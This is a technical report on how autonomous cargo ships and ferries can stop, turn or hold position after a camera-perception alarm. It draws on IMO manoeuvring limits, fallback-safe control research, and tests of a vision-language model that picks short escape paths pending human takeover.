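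Both limits assume a fully loaded ship in calm, deep, open water. The test speed is at least 90 per cent of the ship's speed at 85 per cent of maximum engine output. IMO cautions that the standards cannot directly measure performance in other conditions, even realistic ones. Trials should take place in water more than four times as deep as the ship's draught, because the bottom, banks and passing ships all affect handling. If the cargo ship draws 7 metres, its trials need more than 28 metres of water, and many port approaches are shallower than that.

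The limits are also much looser than typical performance. IMO's stopping model estimates the distance in ship lengths as

$$S = A\ln(1+B) + C.$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the ship's drag before the manoeuvre to its astern thrust, and $C$ allows for the distance covered while the thrust builds up. For a diesel ship, $B$ is typically 0.6 to 1.0. At 12 knots and with 60 seconds to reach full astern thrust, $C$ is about 1.5 for the cargo ship. This gives a stopping distance of 3.9 to 7.1 ship lengths, or about 470 to 850 metres. In IMO's example, a 300-metre steam-turbine tanker at 15 knots needs 15.5 lengths to stop, which explains why the standards leave some discretion for such ships.

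Trial statistics give a less favourable but still comfortable range. The *Guide for Vessel Maneuverability* (2006) from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which sets technical rules for ships, rates stopping performance from one to five based on past sea trials. If the cargo ship displaces 10,000 tonnes, the middle rating covers stops of 5.6 to 10.4 lengths, or about 670 to 1,240 metres. (ABS rates the distance in the original direction, which is slightly shorter than the track reach if the ship veers.) Turning shows a similar gap between the middle rating and the IMO limit. A ship with that rating ends up 2.8 to 3.6 lengths to one side of its original track after turning through 180 degrees, and the limit is 5 lengths.

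The statistics behind these ratings date from 1981, and IMO describes its coefficients as illustrative. Neither can replace trials of the actual ship. The limits are still a useful starting point for a fallback plan because they show what a ship that barely meets the standards can do.

### An unknown object 1,500 metres ahead

Suppose the cargo ship is travelling at 12 knots, or 6.17 metres per second, when the monitor raises an alarm about an object 1,500 metres ahead. At the IMO limit, a crash stop takes $15 \times 120 = 1{,}800$ metres. If the ship slows at a constant rate, its average speed is half its initial speed, so the stop lasts

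$$t = \frac{2 \times 1{,}800}{6.17} \approx 583 \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly ten minutes. A turn at the limit needs $4.5 \times 120 = 540$ metres of advance. The ship therefore cannot count on stopping in time even if it reacts immediately, but it can turn with 960 metres to spare.

Waiting uses up that margin. A 20-second wait, roughly the time GPT-4 took in Sinha and colleagues' hardware tests, costs 123 metres. The ship then has 1,377 metres left, which is enough for the turn but not for the stop. If the ship waits 180 seconds for a remote operator to take control, it covers 1,111 metres. The remaining 389 metres are too little for either manoeuvre. The last moment to begin the turn is

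$$\frac{1{,}500 - 540}{6.17} \approx 156 \text{ seconds}$$

after the alarm. A ship that stops better than the limit has more choice, as the table shows.

| Response from 12 knots | Distance needed | Latest start after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crash stop at the IMO limit | 1,800 m | Too late from the outset |
| Crash stop, longest in the middle ABS rating | 1,244 m | 41 s |
| Crash stop, IMO's model with unfavourable values | 851 m | 105 s |
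| Turn at the IMO limit | 540 m | 156 s |
| Crash stop, IMO's model with favourable values | 467 m | 167 s |

The table shows how much the deadline depends on the individual ship, so the plan should use the ship's own trial results, corrected for its current load and the depth of water. The last row does not show that stopping is better than turning, because it compares a good stop with the poorest acceptable turn. A ship that stops well will probably also turn more tightly than the limit requires.

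All these deadlines need a safety margin. IMO measures both distances from the middle of the ship, so the bow of the stopped cargo ship would be another 60 metres ahead. The object may be larger than its radar echo, or it may mark a danger that begins closer to the ship. The turn helps only if there is safe water to one side.

### Slowing early

Although the ship in this example may not be able to stop in time, slowing down can still help. The benefit depends heavily on when it begins. At a constant deceleration $a$, the distance needed to halve the speed is

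$$\frac{v^2-(v/2)^2}{2a} = \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is three quarters of the full stopping distance. At the IMO limit, the cargo ship would use 1,350 of its 1,800 metres to get from 12 knots to 6. IMO's more detailed model gives a similar share of 75 to 82 per cent.

If the cargo ship goes full astern at the alarm, it reaches the object at 4.9 knots, with a sixth of its original kinetic energy. Waiting 20 seconds before going astern raises the impact speed to 5.8 knots, and waiting 180 seconds raises it to 10.6 knots, with 78 per cent of the energy left. Even 4.9 knots is far too fast if the object is a swimmer, and a propeller running astern is a further danger.

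Slowing down gently can give more time for a decision. If the ship cuts its thrust at the alarm and coasts, the last moment for the turn in the drag model is about 200 to 240 seconds instead of 156. This is an upper limit, because the ship has to keep some thrust to steer. It would probably also need a burst of ahead thrust during the turn to restore the flow past the rudder. Even so, another half minute or more could be enough to complete a check that would otherwise come too late. Slowing down gently is also easy to reverse if the alarm turns out to be false, unlike a crash stop.

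The ship's speed before the alarm matters even more. At 6 knots, the cargo ship has about 311 seconds before it must turn, twice as long as at 12 knots. A stop at the same constant deceleration takes 450 metres instead of 1,800. In IMO's model the improvement is smaller because the propeller takes just as long to reverse, and the ship stops in 1.5 to 2.6 lengths (about 180 to 310 metres). Yabuki and Yoshimura's simulated stop from 6 knots took 2.5 lengths, near the upper end of that range. These results strengthen the case for low speed limits near diving sites and support them in other places where camera perception matters most, such as the approach to a narrow fairway. Low limits lengthen the voyage, though, and weaken steering if they are too low for the wind.

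### Drifting after the stop

Drifting needs no engine power or working thrusters, so it looks like the simplest end state. What it does need is room downwind and down-current, and the time it offers is limited. If the nearest danger in the direction of drift is a distance $D$ away, the current carries the ship at speed $c$ and the wind adds a speed $w$ in the same direction, the ship has

$$t = \frac{D}{c+w}$$

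before it gets there.

Suppose the cargo ship starts a crash stop half a nautical mile (926 metres) from shoal water, and a current of 1 knot runs across its track towards the shoal. At the IMO limit the stop takes 583 seconds, during which the current moves the ship 300 metres sideways. That leaves 626 metres, or about 20 minutes of drifting. If wind then adds half a knot to the drift, the time falls to about 13 and a half minutes. If the ship needs five minutes to restart and regain steering, someone has to decide to leave within about 15 minutes after the ship stops in calm air, or eight and a half in the wind.

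Drifting can also bring the ship closer to the object that caused the alarm. A loose container and a drifting ship move with the same current, so the gap between them changes only because the wind affects them differently. A moored buoy stays in place. If the ship stops 100 metres up-current of the buoy, a 1-knot current carries the ship to it in just over three minutes. If the object has not been identified, it may be unclear which case applies. A few minutes of radar or lidar tracking should show whether the object is moving over the ground. Until then, the ship should avoid stopping up-current of the object in case it is moored.

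### Anchoring

An anchor is a cargo ship's best way to hold position for a long time, because it can work for hours with almost no power. The ship has to be almost stationary before it drops anchor, since at 12 knots the load would probably break the chain or make it run out uncontrollably.

Yabuki and Yoshimura divide anchoring into the approach, the stop, laying the anchor and the moment when the chain brings the ship to rest. In their full-scale trial, the training ship approached at 4 knots with a beam wind of 7.5 metres per second, using the lowest ahead propeller pitch that still let it steer. At 3 knots the crew put the rudder hard over towards the wind. Once the bow was swinging, they went to slow astern without pausing at zero pitch. The ship stopped with its head to the wind and its chain laid out properly. An automated system would have to control the same sequence, and a ship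 without a crew would also need an anchor that the software or a remote operator can release.

Many places are too deep for anchoring. DNV's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), a study by the Norwegian classification society for the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes an imagined 80-metre autonomous cargo ship on the 10.5-kilometre crossing between Horten and Moss in Norway. The water on the route is up to about 200 metres deep. Crews usually let out several times the depth in chain, so anchoring at the deepest point would take 600 metres or more, far more than such a ship carries on one anchor. The three safe harbours that DNV considers relevant have good anchoring conditions in 8 to 40 metres of water, but the ship would have to reach one of them first.

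The seabed has to hold the anchor and be free of cables and pipelines. The ship also needs space to swing as the wind and current change. In 20 metres of water with 100 metres of chain out, the cargo ship's stern could sweep a circle with a radius of about 220 metres. If the anchor drags, the ship is drifting again, and the software may not detect this unless it compares the ship's position with that circle.

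When a ship meets an unknown scene, it can still use the chart to check depth, seabed type and cables before anchoring, because an alarm about the camera image does not make the chart less reliable. However, the chart does not show whether people are underwater. Near a diver flag, an anchor and its chain could kill someone, so the ship should not anchor anywhere the divers might be.

### Holding position with thrusters

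Station-keeping lets a vessel stop quickly relative to the seabed in water of any depth. The vessel measures its position and heading, compares them with the desired values and adjusts its thrusters to correct any difference. It therefore needs a reliable position reference, enough thrust in every direction and enough energy for the whole wait.

The small ferry is well suited to stopping and holding position. DNV's study includes a similar vessel, an 8-metre ferry for 12 passengers with a design speed of 5 knots and four thrusters that can each rotate to push in any direction. Two separate switchboards each power two of the thrusters, so a single electrical fault should not leave the ferry adrift. If it slows at 0.25 metres per second squared, an illustrative rate that should be gentle enough for standing passengers, it stops from 5 knots in about 13 metres and 10 seconds. The cargo ship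 travels farther than that in 3 seconds. From 2 knots, the ferry stops in about 2 metres and 4 seconds.

Holding position takes little thrust in a weak current. If drag grows with the square of speed, a 1-knot current from ahead exerts one twenty-fifth of the force that the ferry overcomes at 5 knots. A current from the side exerts much more force, so it helps to turn the bow into the current or the wind, whichever is stronger. The ferry starts to drift when the combined force of wind and current exceeds what the thrusters can deliver. A fault in the position reference can be harder to notice, because the thrusters then push the ferry steadily towards the wrong place. The camera alarm should not cause such a fault unless the ferry uses the same cameras for positioning.

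Experimental evidence supports the basic method but covers only mild conditions. *Experimental Low-speed Positioning System with VecTwin Rudder for Automatic Docking (Berthing)* (2022) tested a vessel that brakes and holds position with a pair of special rudders while its propeller keeps turning ahead. The system slowed the vessel from 0.37 to 0.03 metres per second in 40 seconds. The vessel left its planned path while braking, but the system brought it back and held it in place for about six minutes. Gusts did not exceed 2 metres per second. Six minutes would be enough for many short waits for a remote operator, but the test provides little evidence about a longer wait in a fresh harbour wind.

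Battery capacity also limits how long the ferry can hold position. DNV assumes that the batteries hold enough energy for a return trip plus an allowance for contingencies. Øie and colleagues would normally not accept a time-limited state as a last resort, because the ship needs another state to enter when it ends. They arrange minimum risk conditions in a hierarchy, with the next one ready if the first fails, and expect a ship in congested waters to have at least two available at any time. After holding position, the ferry could return slowly to the quay or, where the seabed is clear, anchor.

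Cargo ships can also be equipped for station-keeping, at extra cost. DNV's 80-metre ship has two bow thrusters and two rotating thrusters at the stern, and its planned response to a lost communication link is to hold position. Øie and colleagues also describe a simpler method for ships with an ordinary propeller, a rudder and a bow thruster. The ship points into the wind or current and adjusts its propeller speed. This method is less precise than the dynamic positioning used in the offshore industry.

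The illustrative cargo ship has no bow thruster and can only approximate station-keeping. If it needs 3 knots through the water to steer and heads into a 1-knot current, it moves forward over the ground at 2 knots and covers about 1.2 kilometres in 20 minutes. This slow waiting track needs more space than station-keeping but keeps the rudder working. For a ship like this one, it is often better than drifting.

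### When a stopped ship is safer

Stopping makes most sense when the danger lies ahead and stays there, the ship can stop well short of it, and the water around the ship is free of traffic and shoals. Stopping then removes the energy of a possible collision and gives a person time to interpret the scene. The ship should also be able to hold its position, or have a known amount of time before it drifts into danger.

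A stopped ship becomes a new hazard when other vessels have to avoid it. On 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* was travelling at about 16 knots when it hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the Humber Estuary, according to gCaptain's summary of the UK accident investigators' interim report. One person on the *Solong* died, and aviation fuel escaped from a ruptured cargo tank. In the *APL Guam* accident, the *Marcliff* went on to hit a third ship, which was at anchor. These cases show that a stationary ship depends on other vessels keeping a lookout, though they do not show how often anchored ships are hit. A stationary ship also still has duties under COLREG.

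IMO expects designers to assess the risk of stopping in advance. Under the MASS Code, a fallback state should not bring intolerable risk or increase the threat to people, other ships, infrastructure or the environment. Stopping therefore cannot be the fallback state in every situation, because it may meet this requirement in an empty bay but not in a fairway two kilometres away.

The better default for the cargo ship is to slow down at once to a speed at which it can still steer, and to keep enough room to turn. It should stop completely only if it cannot pass the object safely, or once it has reached water where it can anchor or drift for long enough. Wherever it stops, it should keep its engine ready, because it may have to move again before anyone identifies the object.

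Stopping early and holding position is usually the safer choice for the ferry. The main exceptions are when people are in the water near its thrusters or a larger ship is on a crossing course. DNV's example route in Oslo crosses heavy traffic, including cargo and passenger ships. The ferry can stop within two of its own lengths, but a cargo ship heading towards it may need several hundred metres to stop, so the ferry has to check that it is not stopping in the cargo ship's path.

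## Turning away or moving to safer water

A ship that cannot stop safely, or should not stay where it has stopped, has to move. It can alter course slightly to pass farther from the unknown object, go back the way it came, head for a waiting area, or continue past at low speed. Each option requires evidence that the water the ship is heading for is safe, and part of that evidence normally comes from the camera system now in doubt.

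### Where the ship can go

A small course change disrupts the voyage least and works best early. If a stationary object lies dead ahead at distance $d$ and the ship alters course by an angle $\theta$, its closest distance to the object will be

$$c = d\sin\theta.$$

At 1,500 metres from the object, the cargo ship gains 260 metres of clearance from a change of only 10 degrees. If it waits a minute first, the same change gives 196 metres. (The formula leaves out the distance the ship covers while turning, so the real figures are somewhat smaller.)

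The ferry has less room. Suppose, for illustration, that the divers could be anywhere within 50 metres of their flag. To stay clear of that area, the ferry has to alter course by 30 degrees from 100 metres away, or by 56 degrees from 60 metres. Within 50 metres, it is already in the area. On a 100-metre crossing like the one in Trondheim, there may be no route across that avoids it.

Going back is then the obvious choice, and the ferry can do it without turning round because its thrusters push in any direction. Its hull has just passed through this water without hitting anything, which is good evidence that the way is clear, but that evidence is soon out of date. Halfway across at 2 knots, the ferry left the quay 49 seconds ago and needs another 49 seconds to return. A swimmer moving at half a metre per second covers nearly 50 metres in those 98 seconds. Someone could also have been underneath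 the hull during the first passage.

A cargo ship cannot retrace its track in this way. Turning through 180 degrees leaves a ship at the IMO limit 600 metres to one side of its original line, and a ship with the middle ABS rating 340 to 430 metres. Either way, the ship starts back through water it has not sailed. If the fairway is narrower than the turn, the ship would have to go back astern, which it may not be able to do because a ship with one propeller is hard to control when moving astern.

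For the cargo ship, a waiting area chosen before the voyage is usually the better retreat. Voyage planners can check its depth, seabed, cables, usual traffic and room to drift without relying on the ship's cameras. They have to check the route there just as carefully, and the area must be close enough to be useful. At 6 knots, the ship takes 20 minutes to reach an area 2 nautical miles away.

Continuing past the object can be the right choice when every alternative would take the ship through water it has even less information about. In a fairway with shoals on both sides and another ship close behind, the planned route at least has a known depth. The ship should then slow to the lowest speed at which it still steers well and pass as far from the object as the channel allows. This still brings it closer to something it has not identified, so continuing makes little sense if people could be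 in the water along the route.

### What an escape route relies on

The planner for the Greenhopper, a 12.2-metre Danish harbour ferry, works out detours from the electronic chart and the predicted positions of other vessels. *Autonomy for Ferries and Harbour Buses* (Enevoldsen, Blanke and Galeazzi, 2023) describes how it works on a 600-metre fjord crossing in Aalborg. The software lays a grid of possible waypoints over the crossing and uses the chart to remove those on land, in shallow water or too close to a buoy. It then joins the remaining points into routes and calculates when the ferry would reach each one. It discards any leg that would bring the ferry too close to another vessel's predicted position. The planner can repeat this from wherever the ferry is.

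The chart part of this check still works when the cameras are in doubt, but the traffic part is weaker, even though the ferry also has radar, lidar and thermal cameras. Many leisure craft carry no AIS transmitter, so the ferry needs its cameras to tell sailing boats from motor boats, which the collision rules treat differently. Enevoldsen and colleagues state that collision avoidance fails if the ship's picture of the situation is wrong. As a partial safeguard, they base the clearance around other vessels on the ferry's emergency stopping distance, which is about 17.5 metres from 3 knots. The planner also treats every vessel as at least 25 metres long when it calculates the margin.

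The diver flag would probably not trigger this planner. It searches for a detour when a tracked vessel is due to pass too close, and a temporary buoy is neither a vessel nor marked on the chart. If the planner is running and finds no valid route, the ferry either calls its remote control centre or stops and signals an emergency.

Several other sources can support an escape route when the camera cannot, but all of them have gaps.

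| Source | What it can support | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart | Depth, seabed, cables, marked channels | Anything temporary, such as divers, drifting containers or a new barrier |
| Radar | Vessels and large floating objects, also at night and in fog | Swimmers and low objects hidden among echoes from waves |
| Lidar | The position and shape of nearby objects above the surface | Anything underwater or far away |
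| Water just crossed | The hull passed through without contact | Whatever has moved in since, and anyone below the hull |
| Route checked beforehand | Depth, width, turning room and usual traffic | Today's traffic and temporary hazards |

These sources complement one another well for ordinary obstacles. A waiting area that is deep on the chart and empty on radar is a good place to go if sun glare caused the camera alarm. The sources help much less with the diver flag, because each can miss a diver.

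In such a case, the ship has to choose water where the suspected hazard is unlikely for reasons other than what its sensors show. For example, recreational divers are unlikely in the middle of a busy shipping lane or where the seabed is 200 metres down. If the ship cannot identify the kind of hazard, the safest assumption is that the danger lies near the object, so keeping away from the object matters more than taking a short route.

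### Keeping an escape ready before the alarm

A ship that starts planning an escape only after the alarm has to use information it can no longer trust. It can avoid this by planning the escape beforehand and always keeping it available. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies this principle to robot control. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new position.

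The method separates the information that may fail from the information that should stay reliable. For a drone, camera-based position may fail, while its internal sensors still measure tilt and speed. The designers then look for a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only the reliable measurements. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, because it no longer needs to see obstacles to avoid hitting them. Formally, a set of safe states $X_R$ is a recovery set if

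$$f\big(x,\ \pi_R(g(x)),\ w\big) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W.$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle's current state, $g(x)$ the reliable measurements and $\pi_R$ a rule that turns those measurements into control commands. The function $f$ gives the next state, and $w$ is any disturbance, such as wind, within an assumed range $W$. Once the vehicle is in the set, the rule keeps it there under any disturbance in $W$.

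The controller repeats the following steps, many times a minute:

1. It computes a plan for the task and a second plan that leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The second plan may use only the reliable measurements along the way.
2. It requires both plans to begin with the same action.
3. It carries out that action and, if there is no alarm, starts again.
4. If the alarm sounds, it follows the rest of the escape plan that it stored before the alarm.

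This works because the two plans share their first action. After taking it, the vehicle is still on its escape plan, so if an alarm occurs at the next step, the controller does not have to start planning with bad data. The controller also triggers the fallback if it cannot find a pair of plans that meets these conditions.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The controller first kept a landing place available on the near side, then slowed the drone, and crossed only after it had found a way to reach the far side. A comparison controller planned its fallback after the camera failed, and its drone came down on the road. These drone tests assumed a perfect alarm.

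A second set of simulations used an imperfect alarm on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its camera network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the simulations then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The researchers used 100 recorded runs to set the alarm threshold and tested it on 900 more. With missed failures limited to 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of its stops were necessary, because it would otherwise have left the runway.

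For the cargo ship, the narrow fairway takes the place of the road. At the IMO limit, a turn needs 540 metres of advance, and waiting for three warnings in a row can add 37 metres at 12 knots. The ship can therefore turn away to its waiting track until it is about 580 metres from the entrance, provided there is room to one side. Before it passes that point, it should have another escape ready, such as a waiting area beyond the fairway that it can reach using radar, satellite positioning and the chart. If the fairway is 2 kilometres long and the ship slows to 6 knots, it would have to steer without camera perception for about 11 minutes. A ship that cannot do this should wait outside until a person is ready to take over.

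The mathematical guarantee is harder to apply to a ship. In the drone example, the road's location is known, but the controller loses track of the drone. When a ship meets the diver flag, its own position is known precisely, but the location of the dangerous water is not. The ship has no reliable measurement of where the divers are, so it cannot prove that its escape route or waiting area avoids them. A waiting area at sea is also less secure than a field, because other ships can enter it.

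The guarantee also depends on the alarm coming no later than the first serious perception error. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone limit the chance of a miss to

$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \Delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance the designers choose, $N$ is the number of perception failures in the recorded data, and $\Delta$ measures how much failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and 40 recorded failures, the first two terms add up to 7.4 per cent. Nobody can put a useful number on the third for a scene that no one foresaw.

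A ship can apply the method by always keeping an escape route that does not depend on the camera. The ship loses some time this way, because it may have to slow down or take a wider route even when nothing is wrong, but the delay is worthwhile in waters where a late turn is impossible.

Later methods add language models. The drone planner that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested in 2024 keeps several recovery routes open while a slower model selects one. Christensen and colleagues also cite work by Milan Ganai and others (2025) that uses vision-language models to search for safe alternative destinations. Christensen's group argues that such methods need changes before a ship can use them, partly because the MASS Code calls for a handover to a person.

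### Semantic Lookout

Semantic Lookout is the system that Christensen and colleagues built for the time between the alarm and the human takeover. It uses a vision-language model to choose a short movement according to what the scene means. The model does not steer the boat or draw a route. It picks one of several paths that ordinary software has already checked, in the following steps:

1. When the alarm comes, the software takes one image from the forward camera. A small neural network marks every pixel as water or not water, which produces a water mask.
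2. The software generates many short, straight paths from the bow and projects them onto the image. It keeps a path only if every visible point on it lies on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
3. It selects up to 15 of the remaining paths, spread as widely as possible, and draws them on the image with numbers. The number 0 stands for holding position.
4. The vision-language model receives this image and a written instruction. It returns a brief description of the hazard, why it matters and what to do, followed by one number. The instruction tells it to prefer 0 when it is uncertain.
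5. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot or holds position. It does not plan again. The movement ends when an operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the call to the model fails or takes too long, if the answer has the wrong format, or if no path passes the check, the boat holds position and notifies the ROC. An operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

The system still depends partly on the perception that is in doubt. The vision-language model provides a second interpretation of the scene, and may recognise a diver flag for which the object detector has no class. But the paths it chooses among come from a water mask that a neural network makes from the same camera's images. If smoke or glare causes errors in the mask, those paths may be unsafe. For a production system, Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing or supplementing the mask with sensors that measure distance,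 such as radar and lidar.

The 40-pixel margin also covers less sideways distance at closer range, so it is smallest where the boat has the least time to react. With an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels, 40 pixels correspond to 4 metres sideways at a distance of 100 metres, but only 40 centimetres at 10 metres.

### How well the choices matched human judgement

Christensen and colleagues tested the system on the 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. At least 11 people looked at each scene with the same numbered paths. They marked every option they found acceptable and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them marked it.

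The best model setup called GPT-5 with low reasoning effort three times per scene and held position if no two answers agreed. Its choice was acceptable in 68 per cent of the scenes (95 per cent interval 52 to 80). Always holding position was acceptable in 45 per cent (31 to 60), and always taking the path farthest to starboard in 50 per cent (35 to 65). The model's choice was among the raters' one to three favourites in 48 per cent of the scenes, compared with 38 per cent for holding position and 13 per cent for the starboard path.

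The intervals overlap, so the test does not establish a clear advantage. The overlap alone doesn't rule one out either, because all the methods were tested on the same scenes and a scene-by-scene comparison would be more sensitive. The 68 per cent also calls for caution because it comes from the best of 21 model settings, picked on the same 40 scenes. Only six of the 21 did better than always going to starboard. The best setting's result also varied between 59 and 70 per cent depending on how the instruction was worded.

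The breakdown by hazard type is more informative than the average. Each type has only ten scenes, so one scene changes that type's result by 10 percentage points.

| Acceptable choices | Diver flag | Person overboard | Fire | Warning sign | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout (best setting) | 60% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Always hold position | 10% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 45% |
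| Always go to starboard | 70% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The raters accepted holding position in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes. This is a problem for any ferry that stops and holds by default, as in Semantic Lookout. The result supports moving away from a diver flag if the ferry can do so without crossing the area where the divers may be.

According to the table, a boat that went to starboard for every diver flag and person overboard, and held position for every fire and sign, would have chosen acceptably in 27 of the 40 scenes, as many as the best model setting. This simple rule benefits from hindsight, and it assumes the boat already knows what kind of hazard it faces, which is the hard part. Going to starboard may also have suited this harbour more than it would suit another. Still, the comparison suggests that the model may be most useful for recognising the hazard, and that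 a response prepared for each type of hazard could work as well as letting the model choose any path.

A separate test by Christensen and colleagues, which scored the models' written descriptions from 0 to 1, supports this. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.87, well above the best rate of acceptable choices. That score may be somewhat generous because the judge was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, one of the settings under test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for its descriptions but chose an acceptable path in only 45 per cent of the scenes, no better than holding position every time. Diver flags were the hardest to recognise. The best model averaged only 0.62 on them, and models often mistook them for ordinary buoys.

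Human agreement does not show that a path is safe. The raters saw only the single forward image given to the model, had to choose from the same paths, and did not know where any divers were. Every path led forwards, so neither the raters nor the model could choose to go back.

### Fire scenes and live runs

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers could measure whether a choice moved the boat away from danger by marking the position of each fire and simulating the boat moving along the chosen path at 1 knot. After 60 seconds, the boat was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer on average, going to starboard brought it 2.9 metres closer, and holding position made no difference.

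The average depends heavily on one scene, with a result of 19.5 metres. The other nine average about 1.7 metres, a third of the boat's length. During the first 10 seconds, the selected paths took the boat slightly closer to the fire on average, perhaps because all of them started forwards. The options did not include reversing, the most useful movement, which at 1 knot would have added about 31 metres in a minute from a fire dead ahead. The selector did better than the simple rules, but those rules were poorly suited to a fire.

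The simulation also leaves out the time the model takes to answer. The best setting took about 16 seconds per call. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning took about 7 seconds, and 60 per cent of its choices were acceptable. The highest reasoning effort took 59 seconds and reached 55 per cent, so these results give little reason to wait that long.

Christensen and colleagues then ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver flag on a buoy. They raised the alarm by hand, so these runs did not test the anomaly monitor. They used one call to GPT-5 with medium reasoning instead of the three-call vote, and the answer took about 30 seconds. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a low-speed path through the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy. The boat followed the path until an operator in the ROC took control and brought it to a dock. The runs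 show that the parts work together on a real vessel, but they provide little evidence of how often the model would choose correctly.

### From a five-metre boat to a cargo ship

All these results come from one 5-metre research boat, or from images taken by its camera, in one sheltered harbour. The computer-generated fires and signs may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The system also assumes that the boat starts from rest. It fixes the paths at the moment of the alarm and never updates them. A boat moving at its normal 2 knots would travel about 17 metres during a 16-second wait and might already have passed the start of the chosen path, or even its end.

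The ferry can stop first, which takes about 2 metres from 2 knots, and move away once it receives an answer, unless it is already above the area where the divers may be. It would also need cameras or lidar facing astern to have the option of going back.

The cargo ship would need a different design. In 16 seconds at 12 knots, it travels about 100 metres, and it cannot follow a straight line that starts at an angle to its bow. The pixel margin causes another problem. On flat water, a point at distance $D$ appears $fh/D$ pixels below the horizon, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $h$ the height of the camera. Because the sky is not water, a path has to end at least 40 pixels below the horizon, so the longest possible path reaches

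$$D_{\max} = \frac{fh}{40}.$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 20 metres above the water, this distance is 500 metres. A turn at the IMO limit needs 540 metres of advance, so the system would reject every path long enough to show the whole turn. A version for cargo ships would have to use curved paths based on the ship's own turning trials, start them from where the ship will be when the answer arrives, and check them against radar and the chart.

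The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably recognise more diver flags and respond faster. Better recognition would not add the missing paths behind the boat or correct a wrong water mask. The system also does not replan, a design choice that a faster model would make easier to change. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that responds in under 10 seconds and repeats its assessment as the scene develops, with a slower model in reserve for when there is time.

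### The master's approval

A ship that leaves its route may conflict with its voyage plan, the approved description of the route from departure to arrival. Under the MASS Code, every ship has a human master, who may be in the ROC. IMO says that any change the navigation system makes to the voyage plan "should not be possible without an approval" from the master, who must also verify that the change is correct. If the ship has to deviate from the plan, the system should alert the master.

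This takes time that the ship may not have. In the earlier example with the object 1,500 metres ahead, the cargo ship has to begin its turn within 156 seconds of the alarm. A master who is busy with another ship might not have understood the situation by then, let alone checked a new route.

The Code leaves room for faster action in two ways. Under the Code, the system should follow the planned route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation", so moving within those limits does not change the plan. The system should also have a means of avoiding collisions and groundings in line with COLREG, which would make little sense if every evasive turn needed the master's approval. However, the Code does not specify how far or how long a ship may move away before an avoiding action becomes a change to the voyage plan.

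Christensen and colleagues worked from a 2024 draft of the Code and designed their system around this limit. Each movement is short, stays within a set radius and leaves the voyage plan unchanged. The system notifies the ROC, and the operator can override it immediately. The researchers describe the movements as pre-approved, but the software creates the paths from the camera image after the alarm, so only the method for creating them can be approved in advance. It is uncertain whether a national authority would accept this, especially for a path that relies on a water mask nobody has checked.

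Waiting areas are easier to justify because the master can approve them in the voyage plan before departure, along with the routes to them and the conditions for using them. Going to one is then part of carrying out the plan. The master can also approve a corridor wide enough for small course changes. If the cargo ship may deviate by up to 300 metres on either side, the 10-degree change from 1,500 metres fits within the corridor, but a full turn back may not, because it can take the ship 600 metres to one side.

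The limits should therefore vary along the route, with more room in open water and a named waiting area before each narrow passage. Where the chart allows neither, the master should know before the ship enters that it will have little choice but to continue slowly if an alarm occurs there, and should be ready to take control.

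## Keeping to the collision regulations in traffic

When an alarm makes a ship slow, stop or turn, there are usually other ships nearby whose crews do not know about the alarm. They predict what the ship will do next from its movements, its signals and the collision regulations (COLREG). The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) applies to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters navigable by seagoing ships, so it covers both the cargo ship and the harbour ferry. Local authorities can add special rules for harbours and rivers. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that a ferry on the Rhine must yield to all other traffic, while Danish law imposes a similar duty on only three ferry routes.

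The IMO Code is based on the understanding that an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships", and it states that such a ship should comply with COLREG. The Code is voluntary, but ships must comply with COLREG whether or not they follow the Code.

### Lookout, speed and doubt

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", good enough for a full appraisal of the situation. An alarm from the anomaly monitor may mean the lookout no longer meets this standard. Radar and AIS count as available means, but the rule treats them as additions to sight and hearing. It is unsettled whether a camera counts as sight. Questions raised on MarineLink, a trade news site, include how much of another vessel a camera must show before the two are "in sight" of each other, and whether a single light would be enough for software. A person ashore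 can probably restore the lookout by looking at the same image if the picture is clear and only the software's interpretation is in doubt.

Rule 6 requires a speed at which the ship can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. The factors it lists include visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping and turning ability, and the possibility that radar will miss small vessels and floating objects. Suppose 12 knots was a safe speed for the cargo ship only because its cameras could find the small boats that its radar missed. Once the cameras become unreliable, 12 knots may be too fast, even though nothing outside the ship has changed. *MGN 369 (M+F)* (2024), a UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency guidance note on navigating in restricted visibility, adds that a higher speed may leave less time to work out whether a risk of collision exists.

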